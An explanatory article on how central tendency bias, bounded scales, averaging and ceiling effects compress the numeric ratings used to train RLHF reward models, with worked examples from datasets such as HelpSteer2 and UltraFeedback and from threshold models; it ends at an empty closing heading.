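# Central tendency artifacts in numeric ratings used to train reward models

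## How does a numeric rating become a reward signal?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a response a number estimating how good people, or an AI judge, would find it. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many learn from numeric ratings, such as a score of 1 to 5 for each response.

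Numeric ratings tend to bunch together. Raters may avoid the ends of the scale, the scale may have too few steps to show a difference, and averaging several people's scores can pull the results inward. Bunching loses no information if it shrinks every difference between responses in the same proportion. But if two responses of different quality end up with the same score, no later calculation on those two scores can recover the difference.

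### From two responses to two scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect judgements of its responses and train a reward model on those judgements. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

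Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and a language model writes two answers. Answer A explains the scattering of sunlight correctly and briefly, while Answer B is also correct but rambles. Three raters score each answer from 0 to 4, giving A scores of 4, 4 and 3 and B scores of 3, 3 and 2. These are pointwise ratings because each score applies to a single response. The developer averages them, which gives A about 3.67 and B about 2.67, and can then train on the two averages or only on the fact that A scored higher.

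A regression reward model learns the numbers. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a rating $s$, the model outputs a reward $r(x,y)$, and training makes the squared error as small as possible on average over all the rated responses:

$$L_{\text{regression}} = (r(x,y) - s)^2$$

If the model gives answer A a reward of 3.2, it misses by 0.47, and the loss for that answer is about 0.22. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used this loss for ratings of 1 to 10 in experiments with simulated robots and cars, and the other standard loss for judgements of which of two behaviours was better.

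That other loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made:

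$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{other}}))$$

With equal rewards, the model's predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If A's reward is wrongly lower by 1, the loss is 1.31.

Reducing scores to a preference discards the size of the difference between them. A pair with scores of 4 and 1 yields the same training label as a pair with 4 and 3. Meta tried to keep this information when training Llama 2, an open model, by subtracting a margin inside the $\sigma$, so that the rewards had to be further apart when the judgements were. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. A tie, where two responses receive the same score, yields no label.

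### What the reward's size means

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves something undetermined. Add any amount $f(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to one prompt, and it cancels:

$$(r(x,A) + f(x)) - (r(x,B) + f(x)) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

The comparisons therefore determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that a response with reward 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another. They consider it an advantage of regression that its rewards can be compared across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, likewise warns against reading a comparison-trained reward as an absolute utility. But regression rewards are comparable across prompts only to the extent that raters use the scale the same way on each prompt. A regression reward model takes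 its units from the raters' scores, along with any distortions in them.

When developers train the language model against the reward, they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. They may also rescale the reward. Wang and colleagues combined three predicted scores into one (0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence), subtracted the mean for the responses in their dataset and divided by the standard deviation. If all the rewards had been half as far apart, the standard deviation would also have been half as large, so the rescaled rewards would have been the same. Two responses with identical rewards still have identical rewards after rescaling.

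### Three ways of asking, and two kinds of number

The most familiar rating format is a Likert-type scale, which has a few ordered categories, usually five or seven. Lambert's example runs from 1 ("very poor") through 3 ("okay") to 5 ("excellent").

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt, picks the better one, and sometimes grades how much better it is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters choose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction. Raters could not call two valid responses equal, because the researchers wanted them to commit to a preference and noted that one response can be preferable even when both deserve a 3. They collected these judgements on responses that already had ratings, so that they could test the two kinds of reward model on the same data. Practitioners often call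 a graded comparison a Likert scale too, which invites confusion because a 4 on that scale describes how two responses compare rather than how good a single response is.

A continuous scale lets the rater mark any point on a line or move a slider, say from 0 to 100. Psychologists call the line version a visual analogue scale. Both versions still have two ends, but they don't limit the rater to a few categories.

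Averaging ratings makes sense only if they are interval numbers, not just ordinal ones. Ordinal numbers give only an order, so a 4 is better than a 3 by an unknown amount. With interval numbers, equal gaps mean equal differences, as with degrees Celsius. Suppose two raters give one response 4 and 4, and another 5 and 2. The first response has the higher mean, 4 against 3.5. But if "excellent" is so far above "good" that it should count as 8 instead of 5, the second response has the higher mean, 5 against 4. The result changes even though the raters' judgements and the order of the categories stay the same.

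Statisticians usually assume that a rating reflects a latent quality, an unobserved continuous value. The rater moves from one category to the next at certain thresholds on that value, and these thresholds may not be evenly spaced. Squared error treats ratings as interval data, with equal steps between categories. The Bradley-Terry loss appears to need only the order of the responses, but when a developer derives that order from averaged scores, as in the example above, taking the average already assumes equal steps.

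Some recent work tries to avoid assuming that the steps between ratings are equal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats graded comparisons as ordinal data, and Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) do the same for pointwise labels in *WildReward*. They took conversations between people and chatbots, had a language model classify each user's next message as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and discarded the neutral cases, which left about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates the chances that the label exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and fits these chances without assuming equal steps. The final reward is 1 plus the sum of the chances, so chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. This reward is the expected label, which counts each step as exactly one point, so the final calculation still assumes equal spacing.

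### Where the numbers come from

HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA released in June 2024, is a widely used public dataset of human ratings. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Wang and colleagues had about 1,000 raters in the United States score the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three raters per response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2, two more raters scored the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. They then removed the roughly 10% of samples on which the raters still differed by more than 2. In all, the final dataset omits about half of the individual annotations.

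Rater agreement on helpfulness, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after better guidelines and checks, and to 0.791 after the last filter. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing cases on which raters disagree increases the measured agreement. Wang and colleagues trained regression reward models on these scores with squared error. They also converted the scores into pairs for a method that trains the language model directly on preferences, which required discarding every pair with equal helpfulness. This left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,100 training prompts.

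*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, October 2023) collected 63,967 instructions and obtained 255,864 responses, using four models per instruction from a pool of 17. GPT-4, the only rater, scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score meant. It also gave a reason for every score. The researchers averaged the four scores into one number and used the resulting order to train UltraRM, the dataset's best-known reward model, with Llama 2's comparison loss. UltraRM therefore learned from comparisons, even though the dataset consists of ratings.

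The pointwise ratings in both datasets are not fully independent of each other. HelpSteer2's raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other so that the scores would reflect any clear difference in quality, and GPT-4 saw all four responses at once. Cui and colleagues also trained a version of UltraRM on overall scores that GPT-4 had given to each response separately. On one set of human comparisons, this version was 62.0% accurate, compared with 65.2% for the version trained on scores for four aspects. The gap may come from scoring the responses together, scoring them by aspect, or both, since the experiment changed both at once.

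Few human ratings are public. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more, while an AI judge's costs less than a cent. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both fully open human preference data and an account of how they collected it. Developers still commonly train reward models on comparisons. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) models, for example, use the Bradley-Terry approach, and the strongest averages 88.6 on seven benchmarks.

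Numeric scores are now also used in generative reward models, which are language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that ordinary reward models are stronger at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but generative ones gain more from size. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes a generative reward model that reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and adds a ranking score from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). If the two helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking score breaks the tie. For example, if both responses score 4 and the ranking score is 3, the first gains 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 and the second loses 0.5, so they end at 4.5 and 3.5. Each response appears in two such comparisons, and the average of its scores is its base reward in training. The tie-breaker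 suggests that equal scores were common enough to cause problems.

The method for turning scores into rewards has kept changing. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) can judge by several principles at once, but only its overall scores are used as the reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) instead uses the mean of the scores on separate rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a prompt, and compares every response with the same fixed response. Rubrics also produce ties. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) observes that adding up yes-or-no verdicts gives many responses the same total, and replaces each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false".

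### What "central tendency" runs together

Scores can lie close together because the responses are alike. In HelpSteer2, the average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4, with about half the spread of the helpfulness scores, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models that nearly always write coherently. Score compression, in which scores differ less than the qualities they represent, can produce the same histogram.

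Raters can compress scores out of habit. A rater who gives a 4 to a response that deserves a 5, and a 2 to one that deserves a 1, shows central tendency bias, which assessment researchers also call centrality. It differs from severity, the tendency to score consistently lower than other raters. A severe rater who lowers a 5 to a 4 and a 3 to a 2 keeps the two-point gap between the responses.

Even a rater who doesn't favor the middle of the scale can give two answers the same rating when one is clearly better. On a five-point scale, both get a 5 if both deserve the top category. This crowding at the end of the scale is separate from central tendency.

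Averaging compresses scores even when raters use the whole range. If three raters give a response 1, 3 and 5, its mean is 3, the same as if all three had given it 3. Averaging therefore removes the difference between a response that raters disagree about and one they all consider mediocre.

The reward model can compress the ratings further, because the mean is the prediction that minimizes squared error. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between the responses in a group, half of them rated 1 and half rated 5. Predicting 3 for all of them gives an average squared error of 4, while predicting 1 or 5 gives 8. Training therefore pushes the model towards 3, a score that no rater gave. A model that could distinguish the good responses from the bad ones would make more widely spread predictions from the same ratings.

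## Why do human raters avoid the ends of a scale?

Psychologists noticed a pull towards the middle in judgements of time and size long before they studied it in survey answers. Mamassian (2015), in lecture slides, cites Karl Vierordt's 1868 finding that people judge short durations too long and long ones too short. Hollingworth (1910), in *Central Tendency of Judgment*, named the effect and worked out which value judgements are pulled towards. Earlier researchers had seen that errors vanished at some middle value, and a few tried to link that value to the pulse or the swing of the leg. Hollingworth suspected it was just the middle of whatever set the experimenter had chosen.

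To test this, he showed students at Barnard College a grey square for five seconds, waited another five, and had them pick the matching square from 30 on a wall. The squares came in sets of five. After each set he dropped the smallest square and added a larger one, so the same square could be the largest in one set and the smallest in a later one. In the results, reprinted in his *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913), the students judged a 7 cm square 0.21 cm too small when it was the largest in its set and 0.31 cm too large when it was the smallest. They also overestimated most squares regardless of rank, and Hollingworth had to subtract that error before the pattern became clear. In a second experiment he kept the small squares while adding large ones, and the average error on the 5 cm square grew from 0.08 to 1.08 cm. He concluded that people adapt to the median of a set, come to expect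 it, and partly substitute it for what they see.

On rating scales, the name usually refers to people avoiding the end categories. *Zero party data between hype and hope*, an article on the information that customers volunteer to companies, gives the example of respondents ticking "agree" more readily than "strongly agree", and quotes the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who called the bias "one of the most obstinate". But a shortage of 1s and 5s isn't enough to show bias, which is a pattern of error: low qualities get scores that are too high, and high qualities get scores that are too low. If a response deserves a score of $q$, the simplest version of the bias gives it an average score of

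$$E[s \mid q] = c + \lambda(q - c), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

where $c$ is the centre of the pull and $\lambda$ is the share of each difference that survives. The rater described earlier, who turns a 5 into a 4 and a 1 into a 2, has $c = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

Hollingworth could check his students' judgments with a ruler, but there is no comparable measure of the quality of a chatbot's answer, so the bias is much harder to establish there. It is also unclear whether $c$ would be the middle of the scale or, as in Hollingworth's sets, the average of what the rater has been judging. If the responses a rater has been reading average 4, a response that deserves a 3 stays at 3 if the pull is towards the middle of the scale, but rises to 3.5 if it is towards the average.

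### Caution, ignorance and habit

One possible cause is caution, since a 5 can feel like a strong claim and leaves no room to score a later answer higher. A cautious rater would give a 4 even to an answer they were certain deserved a 5, so making the task easier would not help much.

Some evidence of such caution comes from outside rating scales. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports five studies, with 345 to 1,165 participants each, in which people estimated a quantity after considering an informative starting value. Estimates tend to stay too close to such a value, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The paper attributes this effect partly to an aversion to extremes.

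In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, participants bid in an auction against a computer that picked its bid at random from a given range. The experimenters told them that every bid in the range was equally likely, then offered them money for reporting their expectations accurately. A majority still reported beliefs with a peak inside the range, and this held across seven versions of the experiment. These participants had been told the right answer, so difficulty in perceiving it can't explain the peak, although some may have misunderstood or doubted it.

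Raters may also use the middle category to mean "don't know". *Neither agree nor disagree*, a paper on the neutral category in questionnaires, suggests that people choose it to avoid a difficult decision or to hide that they have no opinion, perhaps even when the form offers an "I don't know" option. If this were the main cause, scores would cluster at exactly 3, mostly for responses raters found hard to judge. Raters would still give 5s to excellent responses they understood. A 3 that means "don't know" is in effect a missing rating, but a regression reward model would learn from it that the response is mediocre.

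Raters may also avoid the ends of a scale out of habit. *Co-occurring dominance and ideal point processes* (Merhof and Meiser, 2024) defines response styles as individual preferences for certain categories regardless of the question's content. A rater with a midpoint style would score both easy and hard responses near the middle, while a colleague scoring the same responses would not.

Such habits are only partly a matter of carelessness. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, gave online participants questionnaires with four, five or six categories and measured carelessness in several ways, including response patterns and attention-check questions. Carelessness had only a modest overall relationship with response styles, which varied with the measure and the scale. A developer who screens out careless raters will therefore probably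 keep many who favour the middle.

### An unsure rater's best guess

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Likert Scales and Central Tendency*, Igor Douven (2018) proposed that a rater has a spread of belief over the categories and has to reduce it to one number. This explanation doesn't depend on caution or a fixed habit, and he reported two studies in support. In *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings*, Sadakata, Nobbe Smyth and colleagues (2026) had listeners rate how songlike repeated speech sounded, and drew on Douven's argument that a mid-scale answer can be a rational response to uncertainty.

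Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that a response deserves a 5, a 25% chance that it deserves a 4 and a 15% chance that it deserves a 3. The mean of that belief is

$$0.60 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 3 = 4.45$$

The category nearest the mean is 4, so the rater reports 4, even though 5 is the most likely score by a wide margin. This is sensible if large errors matter more than small ones, because the expected squared error is 0.75 for a report of 4 and 0.85 for a report of 5. A rater who only wanted to maximise the chance of being exactly right would report 5, so this explanation assumes that raters summarise their beliefs with something like the mean.

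The shift is inward because the scale stops at 5, so any doubt about a 5 has to fall on lower scores. Doubt about a 3 can fall on both sides and cancel out. At the bottom of the scale, the mirror image of the same belief has a mean of 1.55, and the rater reports 2. If the rater becomes 95% sure of a 5 and leaves 5% for a 4, the mean rises to 4.95 and the rater reports 5. On Douven's account, raters should therefore return to the ends as they become surer, which a purely cautious rater would not do.

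Xiang, Graeber and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, tested the link between uncertainty and the pull to the centre directly. In their model, a person gets a noisy impression of the true value and already expects values near some average. If the noise and the expected values both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = \lambda \times \text{impression} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{expected average}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

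Here $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. When the impression is noisier, $\lambda$ is smaller and the person relies more on the average.

The researchers recruited 300 people online and had them estimate the number of dots in 240 images, split into six blocks. Before each block, they told participants the average number of dots to expect. Each image appeared for either a tenth of a second or two seconds, at random, and participants then typed an estimate and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. With the shorter exposure, people were less confident and their estimates leaned more towards the block's average. After the researchers accounted for exposure, estimates still followed the true number more closely when confidence was higher, by 5 percentage points per standard deviation of confidence.

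Because exposure time was random, this is good evidence that a poorer view causes a stronger pull toward the average. Mullally (1967) had varied exposure for a similar reason in *The Effects of Exposure Time on the Error of Central Tendency*, treating central tendency as regression to the mean that results from an imperfect correlation. Xiang and colleagues also reanalysed six earlier datasets. In all six, confident estimates followed the true value more closely, but confident people relied significantly less on the average in only one. They attribute this to how little the averages varied in those experiments. They say their results fit a Bayesian model but don't rule out others.

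Counting dots is very different from scoring an essay, because the dots have a right answer and a typed number has no top category. The two Bayesian accounts also differ. People in the dot experiment used the average to form their belief, whereas Douven's rater shifts the score when turning a belief into a single number. A rater who skims a long proof might well do both.

### Why a good guess can be a poor label

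Shrinking an uncertain estimate toward the average makes it more accurate on average. Suppose the true qualities and the noise in a rater's impressions both have a variance of 1. Reporting the raw impression gives an expected squared error of 1. Moving halfway to the average, as the formula recommends with $\lambda = 0.5$, cuts the error to 0.5. If each score were used on its own, the shrunken score would be better.

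A reward model learns from differences between many scores, and shrinkage can distort those. If $\lambda$ and $c$ are the same for every response, and the rater can report fractions, the distortion is harmless because all the gaps shrink in proportion. But raters are surer about some responses than others. Take a difficult proof that deserves a 5 and a simple recipe that deserves a 4, with an expected average of 3. If the rater is unsure about the proof, with $\lambda = 0.4$, and confident about the recipe, with $\lambda = 0.9$, their typical scores are

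$$3 + 0.4 \times (5-3) = 3.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 + 0.9 \times (4-3) = 3.9$$

The better response now has the lower score. Hiring more raters with the same doubts would only make that wrong order more certain. The scores don't record how sure the raters were, so a developer who sees only 3.8 and 3.9 can't tell that the order is wrong.

The mean of several raters' scores is also too close to the expected average, because each rater shrinks their score as if they were the only one rating the response. Suppose three raters independently get the impression that a response deserves a 5, each with $\lambda = 0.5$ and an expected average of 3. Each reports 4, so the mean is 4. Someone who saw all three impressions could average them, which would cut the noise variance to a third, raise $\lambda$ to 0.75 and move the best estimate to 4.5.

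### Raters who favour the ends

Some people do the opposite and prefer the end categories, which psychologists call an extreme response style. Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025) write in *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles* that midpoint responding usually reduces the variance of the answers, while extreme responding adds variance unrelated to the question. In one study they cite, extreme responding cut the variance that researchers could explain from 69.5% to 53.5%. The form's layout can also matter, since researchers have found effects from the distance between the options and from whether they run across or down the page.

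One of the models they use shows how far a habit can move a score. Applied to five categories numbered $k = 0$ to $4$, and with its slopes set to 1, it gives

$$P(\text{category } k) \propto \exp(kq + e_k t + c_k)$$

In their setting, $q$ is a trait of the person answering, but it can also stand for the latent quality of a response. The rater's style is $t$, and the weights $e_k$ are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so a positive $t$ favours the ends of the scale and a negative $t$ favours the middle. The constants $c_k$, which are −2, −1, 0, −1 and −2 in their simulations, make the middle category the most likely for an average response. The table applies this to a strong response with $q = 2$, with the categories relabelled 1 to 5.

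| Rater's style | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the middle ($t = -1$) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.99 |
| No particular style ($t = 0$) | 9% | 24% | 66% | 4.56 |
| Favours the ends ($t = 1$) | 2% | 12% | 86% | 4.84 |

All three raters see the same quality, and each gives an average response ($q = 0$) a 3 on average, so style affects how far apart the two responses appear but not their order. The order becomes unreliable when different people score different responses, because a very good answer scored by a rater who favours the middle can easily end up below a good one scored by a rater who favours the ends.

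The model treats the two styles as opposites, but a person could also favor both the ends and the exact middle, avoiding the 2s and 4s. Schoenmakers and colleagues found that standard statistical criteria can distinguish these possibilities in simulated data if there are enough people and questions and the styles are strong enough.

Ratings can also be biased towards the ends of the scale across a whole dataset. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* analyses one study's ratings of a set of items and finds a pattern like the one its simulations produce when raters are biased towards the edges of the scale. The paper proposes correcting for this with a statistical model of how raters use the categories. Developers therefore can't assume that human scores always bunch in the middle, or correct every dataset by stretching its scores outward by the same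 amount.

### Does removing the midpoint help?

If the middle category attracts people who don't want to decide, an obvious response is to remove it. A scale of 0 to 4, like HelpSteer2's, has a midpoint at 2, while a scale with four or six categories makes the rater lean one way. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, a national survey, left out neutral midpoints because its researchers worried about satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. They thought satisficing was especially likely on uncomfortable topics, but acknowledged that the literature disagrees about midpoints.

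*Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review of a method for collecting expert opinion over several rounds, presents arguments for keeping a midpoint. Experts may be truly neutral, especially on obscure or emerging topics, and a midpoint lets them say so. Some researchers also argue that people choose the middle because the question is unclear, in which case the remedy is to write a better question. In response scoring, a rater might choose the middle because they can't tell whether "helpful" includes being brief. Without a midpoint, the same rater would have to guess, and the developer would get a definite score based on no more knowledge.

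In a student study, Martincova (2025) compared a seven-point scale, a six-point scale, and a six-point scale with a separate "don't know / not applicable" option. The questionnaire's measurement properties did not differ significantly between the three. People's tendency to choose the midpoint was uncorrelated with their tendency to satisfice, which suggests that not every middle answer is a lazy one. When asked what the midpoint meant, respondents gave various answers, and one of the most common was that they were unable to decide.

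*Psychometric evaluation and comparison of three questionnaire versions measuring "Positive Health"* (Schmahl, Steinhäuser and Goetz, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger sample. The researchers sent different versions of a health questionnaire to Germans aged 60 to 70, and more than 2,000 people returned each version. A six-point version without a midpoint and a five-point version with one both had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85, which measures how closely the answers to different questions go together. Differences between the groups weaken the comparison. The researchers describe the assignment as random, but people who returned the six-point version were 61 on average and half were employed, while those who returned the five-point version were 66 on average and 7% were employed. Much of the problem also wouldn't show up in alpha, because alpha stays the same if everyone's answers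 shrink towards the middle by the same proportion. And a six-point scale still has ends, so a rater who gives a 4 instead of a 5 on the five-point version can just as easily give a 5 instead of a 6 on the six-point version.

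## What does a bounded scale do to differences in quality?

Scores can bunch together even when raters perceive quality without bias. Suppose a rater's impressions are noisy but right on average, with no pull towards the middle. The rater still has to turn each impression into a whole number from 1 to 5, and this step alone can shrink or remove the differences between responses.

### The threshold model

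The idea that raters change category at certain thresholds of latent quality becomes a full model, called a threshold model or cumulative link model, once it includes the raters' errors. If a response has latent quality $q$, a rater's impression of it is $q$ plus random noise. In the examples below, the noise follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so one unit of quality is the typical size of a rater's error. Four thresholds, $t_1$ to $t_4$, cut the line of possible impressions into five stretches. The rater gives a 1 to anything below $t_1$, a 5 to anything above $t_4$, and a rating of $k$ to an impression between $t_{k-1}$ and $t_k$. The chance of each rating is

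$$P(s = k \mid q) = \Phi(t_k - q) - \Phi(t_{k-1} - q)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal value falls below $z$, and $t_0$ and $t_5$ are minus and plus infinity. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), who wrote a tutorial on such models for psychologists, a category lies between thresholds at −1 and 1. If $q$ is 0, its chance is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68.

The average rating has a simpler form. Every rating starts at 1 and gains a point for each threshold that the impression passes, and the chance of passing a threshold $t$ is $\Phi(q - t)$. So

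$$E[s \mid q] = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \Phi(q - t_j)$$

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) illustrates uneven thresholds with people who move easily from a 3 to a 4 but reserve the 5 for something exceptional. The table shows the average rating for four qualities under three sets of thresholds.

| Thresholds | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 3.00 | 3.93 | 4.62 | 4.93 |
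| Wide middle (−2.5, −1, 1, 2.5) | 3.00 | 3.54 | 4.15 | 4.67 |
| Top reserved for the exceptional (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 2.5) | 2.94 | 3.69 | 4.24 | 4.69 |

With even thresholds, the first unit of quality adds 0.93 to the average rating, the second 0.69 and the third only 0.31. The wide middle compresses the scores more at first, but its steps are nearly equal, at 0.54, 0.61 and 0.52. A developer could nearly undo that compression over this range by multiplying all the differences by the same number. No single multiplier would correct the differences under even thresholds, although even thresholds look fairer.

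Uneven compression can change which of two chatbots gets the higher average rating. Suppose one chatbot writes two answers of quality 2, and another writes one of quality 1 and one of quality 4. The second has the higher average quality, 2.5 against 2. With even thresholds, the first chatbot gets the higher average rating, 4.62 against 4.46, because the scale has almost no room to rate the answer of quality 4 above those of quality 2. With the wide middle, the second chatbot gets the higher average rating, 4.24 against 4.15.

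The threshold model also shows why the causes of bunching are hard to tell apart. The unsure rater described earlier moves every impression halfway towards an expected average, here 0, before choosing a category. With even thresholds, this rater gives a 5 when half the impression exceeds 1.5, so the impression itself must exceed 3. An unbiased rater with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 would give exactly the same ratings, so we cannot tell from the ratings alone which rater produced them.

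The model can't properly describe raters who use a 3 to mean "don't know", wherever its thresholds are placed, because it assumes that the middle category lies between its neighbours. *General mixture item response models with different item response structures* (Tijmstra, Bolsinova and Jeon, 2018) proposes a two-step model for such raters, in which they first decide whether to give an informative answer and, if so, choose among the other four categories.

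### Ceilings and floors

The shrinking of steps near the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect, and the same shrinking near the bottom is called a floor effect. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, describe the main feature of these effects as bunching that makes a measure insensitive to changes in the latent variable. The ratings also vary less near the ends of the scale. With evenly spaced thresholds, the standard deviation of a single rating is about 1.01 at quality 0 and 0.29 at quality 3, even though the noise in the rater's impressions is the same at both.

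When a response deserves the top score of 5, rating errors can only lower its score, so its average falls below 5. Better responses can raise the average only by the small amount that remains. A scale that worked well for mediocre chatbots will therefore separate good ones poorly, even if the raters and their standards stay the same.

Ceilings can also make an improvement appear to work better for some responses than for others. Suppose an editor raises the quality of every response by one unit. With even thresholds, ratings rise by 0.93 points for responses that started at a quality of 0 and by 0.31 for those that started at 2. An analyst who took the ratings at face value would conclude that editing helps the weaker responses three times as much, but this difference, which statisticians call an interaction, comes entirely from the scale.

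It can be hard to tell whether a ceiling caused a particular result. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute over a 2008 experiment by Schnall, which found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and its participants gave higher ratings overall. Schnall argued that too many of them had given ratings at the top of the scale for a difference to show. Other researchers reanalysed the data in several ways and mostly disagreed with her. One simulated the ceiling and estimated that the replication still had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

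Šimkovic and Träuble ran simulations with several kinds of bounded data. In general, bias and uncertainty both grew as the ceiling or floor became stronger. In the most troubling cases, the conclusion became more biased and more certain at the same time. Ceilings and floors also hid real effects and interactions. Tests that use only the order of the scores did best on discrete data such as ratings, while transforming the scores helped when the transformation matched the kind of ceiling.

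### One rating or many

Average ratings don't show how often raters score a single pair of responses in the right order. With the even thresholds, if one rater scores a response of quality 2 and another scores a response of quality 3, the better response gets the higher score only 29% of the time. The scores tie 66% of the time and reverse the order 5% of the time. For responses of quality 0 and 1, which are just as far apart, the better one scores higher 63% of the time, with 22% ties and 15% reversals.

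More ratings may reveal which of two tied responses is better, but only because raters are noisy. Without noise, raters' impressions of both responses would always be above the top threshold of 1.5, so both would receive a 5 every time, however many ratings were collected. With noise, impressions fall below the threshold 31% of the time for the response of quality 2, but only 7% of the time for the response of quality 3. Over enough ratings, the better response therefore gets a larger share of 5s and a higher average.

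This takes a fair number of ratings, because the two averages differ by only 0.31. With three independent ratings of each response, the typical random error in that difference is about 0.40, larger than the difference, and with 25 ratings of each it falls to 0.14. The noise also has to be about equally large for both responses. If raters agree closely about one and disagree widely about the other, more ratings can lead to the wrong answer.

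### When the average is wrong

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats ratings as interval numbers. They showed that this can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist, miss ones that do, or get the direction of a difference wrong.

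All three can occur on a scale with evenly spaced thresholds. Suppose raters agree more about a recipe than about three poems, so the spread of their impressions, $\sigma$, is 1 for the recipe and 2 for each poem. The chance of passing a threshold becomes $\Phi((q-t)/\sigma)$, which gives the following average ratings.

| Response | Latent quality | Spread of impressions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
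| Recipe | 2 | 1 | 4.62 |
| First poem | 2 | 2 | 4.23 |
| Second poem | 2.5 | 2 | 4.44 |
| Third poem | 3 | 2 | 4.62 |

The first poem is as good as the recipe but scores 0.39 lower. The second is better than the recipe but still scores lower, and the third is a full unit better but scores the same. Impressions of the poems vary widely, and low ones reduce the average score, while those far above the top threshold still get only the top rating. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging across several ordinal measures does not solve the problem.

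Bürkner and Vuorre trace the errors to three sources. The first is unequal spread, as in the poems, and a metric analysis may not reveal it. The second is that ratings don't follow a bell curve, particularly when many of them are at the ends of the scale. The third, which they consider the most important, is that the distances between categories are unequal.

The difference also appears in real ratings. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), a blog post on Bayesian statistics, compares star ratings of 30 films under a metric model and an ordered-probit model, the threshold model with bell-curve noise. The two models ranked the films quite differently, and one film came out well above another under the threshold model but below it under the metric one. The threshold model also matched the observed counts of each star rating much better.

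But a better fit does not prove that the threshold model's ranking is right. The recipe and the second poem each get a 5 from 69% of raters, but 93% give the recipe at least a 4, compared with 84% for the poem. The recipe also has a larger share of ratings that are at least a 3 or at least a 2. It would therefore have the higher average whatever values a developer gave the five categories, as long as the values kept their order. The threshold model ranks the poem higher only because it assumes that impressions form a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, the poem's low ratings imply that some of its 5s stand for impressions far above the top threshold, which the scale could not record.

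### Is it usually safe to treat ratings as numbers?

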